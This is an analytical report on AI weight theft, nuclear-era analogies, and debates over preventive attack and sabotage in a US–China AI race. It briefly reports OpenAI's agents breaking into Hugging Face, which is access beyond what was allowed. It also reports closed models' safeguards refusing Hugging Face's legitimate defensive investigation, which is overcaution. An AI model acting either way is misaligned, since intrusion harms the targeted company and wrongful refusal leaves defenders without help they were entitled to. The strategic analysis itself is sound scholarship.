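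A model is also harder to distinguish from a method than a bomb is from a centrifuge, because a model, unlike a bomb, can help design a better one. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and study new model architectures. The more AI research a model can do, the more a thief with plenty of chips could gain from its weights, and the less it would matter that newer models soon overtake it.

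### The limits of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of such comparisons argue, as Ord conceded, that the bomb was a weapon and that companies now do much of the research. They add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that experts disagree about the dangers, and that nobody can predict its development well. Several of these differences affect the consequences of a theft.

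One explosion showed that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, but AI has no equivalent test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, criticises both Epoch and CAISI for testing models in a simple standard set-up, without the software tools that the models learned to use in training. A government that wanted to know whether theft had closed the gap would have to choose between measurements like these.

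General Groves could keep people out of Los Alamos, but the private companies that hold AI secrets make their money by letting customers use their models. Stronger protection costs a company revenue, and its competitors may not adopt it. It is also less clear what counts as a secret. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may break a company's terms of service without breaking any law, and several companies give their weights away.

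A strict ban on sharing model weights would also hinder AI's many civilian uses. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports their argument that defenders against hackers need models as capable as the attackers'. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack. No one could have argued that publishing the implosion design would help defenders in this way.

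The AI leader's advantage is also much less certain than America's was in 1945. The American nuclear monopoly was complete for four years, while the AI lead has been partial and has changed quickly. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then rose back to about nine by that November. Experts disagree about whether a lead of several months could ever become decisive. If it could, even a few months would be very valuable; otherwise, a theft that closed the gap would matter commercially but would not change the balance of power. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, included in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. This suggests that theft could raise the risk of accidents even when neither side gains a decisive weapon.

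Hatz replies to the critics that most of the works she reviewed do not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons. They use nuclear history for concepts that help describe the differences, for examples of failed policies, and for proof that governments once seriously discussed radical ideas such as international control. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Applying the distinction between information and material to AI is useful in the same way, because it shows that stolen weights remove a different obstacle than stolen bomb designs do.

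This is a good defence of using the history to ask questions. It is a weaker defence of using the history to predict how rivals would behave, because a list of differences does not show how much each one matters. The freedom to consider radical ideas also has a drawback, since nuclear history includes precedents for preventive attack as well as for international control.

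## Studies of preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

No state has attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI, so researchers who study the danger reason from past wars, formal models and invented scenarios. They disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme of the views it cites and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme.

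The closest real event so far was Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran was already at war with the United States, and most attacks on nuclear plants have also happened during existing wars.

### Four variables behind an attack

Burdette and Demelash released their study as a working paper in 2025, and the American research institute RAND then published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, and whether it would tempt one of them to use force. They do not try to settle whether AGI is technically close.

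In their account, a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes force is a cost-effective way to hold off its decline. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they judge this by four variables: the nature of the expected shift, how well each kind of preventive action would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict is, whether as war or as excessive demands from a stronger rival.

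Applied to the two atomic cases, the variables look like this:

| Variable | Soviet Union, 1945–1950 | China, 1960–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Large, but officials expected it around 1953, and the Soviet army was already a threat | Kennedy feared a historic disaster; Robert Johnson expected no real change |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Few bombs before 1949 and poor knowledge of targets | A delay of perhaps four to five years, if the bombs hit the right plants |
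| Cost of an attack | Probable loss of Western Europe; revulsion at home and among allies | Possible attack on Taiwan; political damage in Asia |
| Inevitability of conflict | Advocates thought war nearly certain; Kennan and the early military studies did not | Johnson expected a cautious China; Bundy feared the political consequences more |

In both cases an attack seemed likely to bring heavy losses, with uncertain results. Officials disagreed much more about the size of the shift in power and the likelihood of conflict, often when they had the same information. Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor also fits the framework, but there the conditions favored an attack because Israel had a single target and a long-standing enemy.

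The framework's fit with the nuclear cases is weaker confirmation than it looks. Burdette and Demelash cite Fearon, Levy, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe, some of whom developed their ideas on nuclear programmes, so the framework already contains much of what scholars learned from these cases. It also doesn't specify how much of one variable makes up for a lack of another. Truman's refusal to attack is easy to explain with the framework, but an attack in 1948 would also have been easy to explain if he had ordered one because he thought war was certain.

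### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. They make this comparison for preventive war in the working paper and for preventive attacks, which could be much smaller than a war, in the RAND version.

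There are good reasons to expect this difference. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to attack with fewer losses. A state that fears a rival's monopoly has to attack before anyone knows whether the rival's system will work, and the rival may soon become far stronger and could then retaliate.

The atomic record only partly supports Burdette and Demelash. The United States had a monopoly and declined to fight for it. The wartime raids on the Norwegian heavy-water plant were meant to prevent a German monopoly, but the Allies were already fighting Germany. The two Israeli raids are better evidence, because Israel is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East and attacked neighbours that might have ended its monopoly. However, Israel faced little risk in attacking, which would not be true of the United States attacking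 China or China attacking the United States.

No state has attacked a rival in peacetime to stop it from becoming the first to have the bomb. Until Hiroshima, few governments outside the wartime alliance knew that anyone was close. So the atomic record can't show whether a state that saw a rival's monopoly coming would have tried to prevent it. That is the part of the comparison that matters most to whoever is behind in AI.

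The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, divides a Chinese-American race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. In the atomic race, almost all the American talk of attack came in the third phase and the first year of the fourth. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. Even in 1949, Washington believed for more than three weeks that it was still in the third phase after the fourth had begun. At least one published American proposal already concerns the second phase. It would have Washington consider striking the data centres that train and run the Chinese system if China made a surprise breakthrough, even before China had AGI.

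### What leaders believe

In the RAND version of their study, Burdette and Demelash find that the odds of attack are highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first state's advantage to last. Import AI concludes from this that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could make a war more likely, even though it seems plainly right to do so.

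More information can also make an attack look less worthwhile, as it did in the Chinese case, when Robert Johnson spent much of 1963 working out what a Chinese bomb would change. Analysts who studied AI as carefully might find that it changes less than leaders fear. If they found that it changes more, briefing the leaders would make an attack look more worthwhile, which is the concern raised in Import AI.

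*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Policymakers with no evidence or experience of a superintelligent system will probably dismiss the idea as science fiction, destroying a rival's programme may be impossible, and a state would hardly go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's best AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

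Stalin received stolen reports about the atomic bomb for four years but ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. A leader who dismisses AGI today might likewise change course within weeks of a convincing demonstration, with much less time to think than before it.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* is a Spanish-language notice of another RAND paper that draws on the history of nuclear proliferation. It suggests that not knowing what AGI will do can make the pressure to act especially strong, but that leaders may also avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. The formal models of hidden programmes and uncertain power shifts similarly differ on whether uncertainty encourages or discourages action.

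*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies the disagreement to policy. Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a fast, transparent race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The atomic record fits Kreps's argument in one respect, since Washington misjudged Soviet progress for as long as the Soviet programme stayed hidden. But transparency in 1947 would have shown the Americans that the Soviets had a half-built reactor and no bomb, which an advocate of a strike would have wanted to know.

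In the same volume, Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from nuclear deterrence. Finding and destroying every weapon of a well-prepared nuclear power would be extremely complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. Even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, losing the race to AGI is less catastrophic than the advocates of force assume. The political scientist Karl Mueller replies in effect that a leader who wrongly thought a disarming strike was near might attack anyway.

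### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act well before anyone has a monopoly. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built it could lose control of it and put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a threatened state to disable the project, and because every leading state can foresee this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

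"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. The paper describes a series of increasingly severe actions a state could take. It compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but the other nuclear parallels in this table do not come from the paper.

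| Step | Example against an AI project | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Stuxnet |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power supply, deleting code | None before the computer age |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or power plants | Osiraq, 1981 |
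| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening other assets | The Soviet army's threat to Western Europe |

Their case for sabotage rests partly on how exposed AI projects are. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. Training runs are also unpredictable even without sabotage, so a saboteur could pass off the damage as bad luck.

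Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell and the American planning against China as evidence that fear of a rising rival leads people to consider extreme measures. They infer from the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles that states should agree not to fortify their data centres, since a state that feels safe from sabotage may try for dominance. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and letting rivals inspect them, much as a treaty let states make unarmed flights over each other's territory.

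"Superintelligence Strategy" cites two precedents for preventive war that are weaker than it suggests. It says that Russell "proposed preventive nuclear strikes", but he wanted an ultimatum first. US officials made plans to attack China's nuclear program but decided to let China test a bomb. In both cases, people in a leading country considered attacking one that was behind, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends at least as much on what the country behind would do.

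The Soviet Union's known agents in the Manhattan Project copied documents and measurements in the 1940s, and are not reported to have damaged anything. But for most of that time the Soviet Union was an American ally and wanted the project to succeed against Germany, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a rival would act in peacetime. After 1945, when the United States already had a monopoly on the bomb, Moscow relied on a crash programme of its own and on its army in Europe. The army was a threat to Western Europe rather than to the American bomb, and it seems to have weighed on Washington more than sabotage could have.

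### The critics and the reply

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique published by RAND. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay. He thinks the threat of attack is not a credible deterrent, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for starting one. A state that finished first might also be able to block the threatened attack.

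Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and attack because of a misreading. He also thinks Hendrycks and colleagues misunderstand the Cold War. MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response.

American experience with China supports several of these objections. Even a handful of Chinese plants seemed too many for a non-nuclear air attack, and the planners misjudged Baotou despite having aerial photographs. Photographs would reveal less about an AI project, because a data centre that trains a dangerous new model can look like one that answers customers' questions.

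Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and want states to develop more ways to damage AI projects through computer networks, which would make the number of buildings less important. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. These measures address the objection about targets better than the one about thresholds. Better inspections would show what a rival is doing, but governments would still have to agree on when it becomes intolerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the hard problems.

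In a later reply to critics, quoted by Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", ASI meaning artificial superintelligence. This is Fearon's commitment problem applied to AI. If the claim is sound, showing that MAIM is dangerous does not show that anything safer is available, because rivals could put little trust in each other's promises.

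*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a problem that could end deterrence by threat of sabotage even if both sides wanted to keep it. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may one day advance AI without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs without obvious targets. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's projects and to sabotage them. Nuclear programmes show how hard it is to maintain both conditions. After the 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel could still bomb Iran, but inspectors could no longer tell them where the enriched uranium was.

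### Reassurance and resilience

Patell and Guest accept that promises are hard to believe and look for ways to make them more believable. They consider a future in which only the United States has powerful AI and other states fear "trampling", their term for using a decisive advantage to end other states' independence. The United States could try to show beforehand that it would not do this.

They see two main difficulties. Breaking a promise that would do the country serious harm today may do it little harm once AI has made it much richer and stronger. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds when domination becomes possible. A public pledge is weak by itself, since voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an enemy. They would add limits written into the rules that AI systems follow, safeguards on who may use those systems, and perhaps,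 much later, technical mechanisms that remove the option of domination altogether. They think a rival that is sure of both American dominance and American hostility probably can't be completely reassured. A rival that doubts either might need much less reassurance.

Truman's rejection of preventive war in 1950 was a pledge of this kind, and it did not stop Moscow from fearing a great war. He announced a large military build-up in the same broadcast, so the Soviets had good reason to discount the pledge. We don't know whether Stalin would have been more frightened without it. The Baruch Plan is closer to what Patell and Guest want, because it would have bound the United States too, though only after other countries.

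Other researchers want to make an attack useless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to develop AGI will keep an overwhelming advantage, endangers the United States. Their "Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could withstand the arrival of AGI whichever country developed it first. It would not restrict the pace of American research or aim at winning the race. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War measures that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, rather than on the preventive-war debate of the 1940s.

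Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar but adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both would also gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and harden and disperse their systems. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state dominate. Much of his case depends on this forecast. If progress were sudden, a rival might not have time to rely on its resilience, and he concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden leap could be tempted to act.

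In the late 1940s the Soviet Union happened to be resilient to attack. Its large army, long distances and hidden sites did much to discourage American planners. But this resilience also made it more frightening to its neighbours, and a hardened AI industry might have the same effect.

### What the games test

RAND also runs games in which participants play officials facing a crisis over AGI. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In one series, described in *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that the players' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that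 the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding about beliefs, and it comes from observing people's choices rather than from theory. The evidence is still limited, because the designers decide what the players know and the players lose nothing if they start a war. More games would show how people respond to a given scenario, but not how often real governments face it or how often they would attack. Burdette and Demelash's scenarios have the same limit. They can test whether the steps from a power shift to a war are consistent with each other, but calling the probability of attack "low" remains a judgement, since nobody has a set of AI races in which to count the attacks.

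American deliberations over China suggest one way games might mislead. Players resemble the officials who drew up plans in 1963, when Kennedy was asking what could be done. Decisions became more cautious once they meant risking aircraft, even a single spy plane. The demand to bypass normal procedures still deserves serious attention, because those slow procedures produced Robert Johnson's study.

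### Two lessons for security at AI developers

The first lesson writers have drawn from atomic espionage is that developers should prevent theft. The 2021 report *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying narrows the leader's advantage and makes competitors more hostile to each other, both of which could make a race more dangerous. A leader with a smaller margin has less room to slow down for safety, and a government that finds spies in its laboratories is less willing to cooperate.

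The atomic record supports the claim about the lead, since the Soviet test probably came one to three years earlier than it would have without the spies. It gives less support to the claim about enmity. The Nunn May case made Washington more secretive, but Truman kept trying to cut his military budget even after Fuchs's arrest. The Soviets also got most of the benefit of the theft while Washington knew little about it. American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying AI models while the copying was still going on, so resentment could build earlier in an AI race than it did over the bomb.

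Theft that narrows a leader's lead could make war more or less likely. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the state with a monopoly is the more likely attacker, theft could reduce the danger by ending the monopoly sooner. It could also push the leader to attack while it still has the advantage. The historical record doesn't show which effect is stronger, because the Truman administration didn't know that theft had shortened its monopoly when it decided against attacking.

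The second lesson is that strong security has a drawback, since a rival that cannot steal may turn to sabotage or attack. In an invented example, a state is six months behind and fears what the leader will do with its advantage. Sabotage that delays the leader by four months leaves the state two months behind, so it may have to strike again. If the leader retaliates and sets it back three months, the gap grows to five. Stealing the newest model might close most of the gap for a while without destroying anything. But theft would not remove the fear of a system the leader has not finished training, so even a successful thief might have a reason for sabotage.

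*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one would have to threaten missile strikes, risking nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortified data centres for a related reason, but they also want model weights kept away from terrorists and other rogue actors. These aims conflict in practice, because security that keeps out a criminal group may also keep out the foreign intelligence service whose access was supposed to reassure its government.

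The atomic record offers almost no evidence here, because Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done if every spy had failed. The closest comparison is China, which lost Soviet help in 1959–60 and then finished its bomb on its own. But China had no realistic way to force Moscow to resume the aid, and Moscow was not threatening to use a new advantage to end Chinese independence. A state in the position Patell and Guest describe would have more to fear and, if it had nuclear weapons, more means to act.

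Fuchs's reports on the size of the American arsenal are the best evidence that spying can calm a rival. Without them, Soviet leaders might have imagined that the United States had hundreds of bombs. But the reports also gave Stalin less reason to accept international control of atomic energy.

Mueller's contribution to the RAND volume describes three ways to avert attacks on an AGI programme: making them unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish them, and offering the rival something better, such as transparency or shared technology. Hardening and concealment, which the second lesson tends to treat together, both make an attack less likely to succeed, but they affect a rival's fears differently. A rival can roughly estimate the computing power of a visible, well-guarded data centre but has to guess at that of a hidden one. A government that guesses wrong may attack, as the United States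 did in Iraq in 2003.

The attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues think most likely are harder to punish. Mueller points out that a government may never learn who was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination, and cannot retaliate until it does. A thief may also go unidentified. If a developer protected its weights but could not trace sabotage, a rival might therefore turn from theft to sabotage with little added risk of retaliation.
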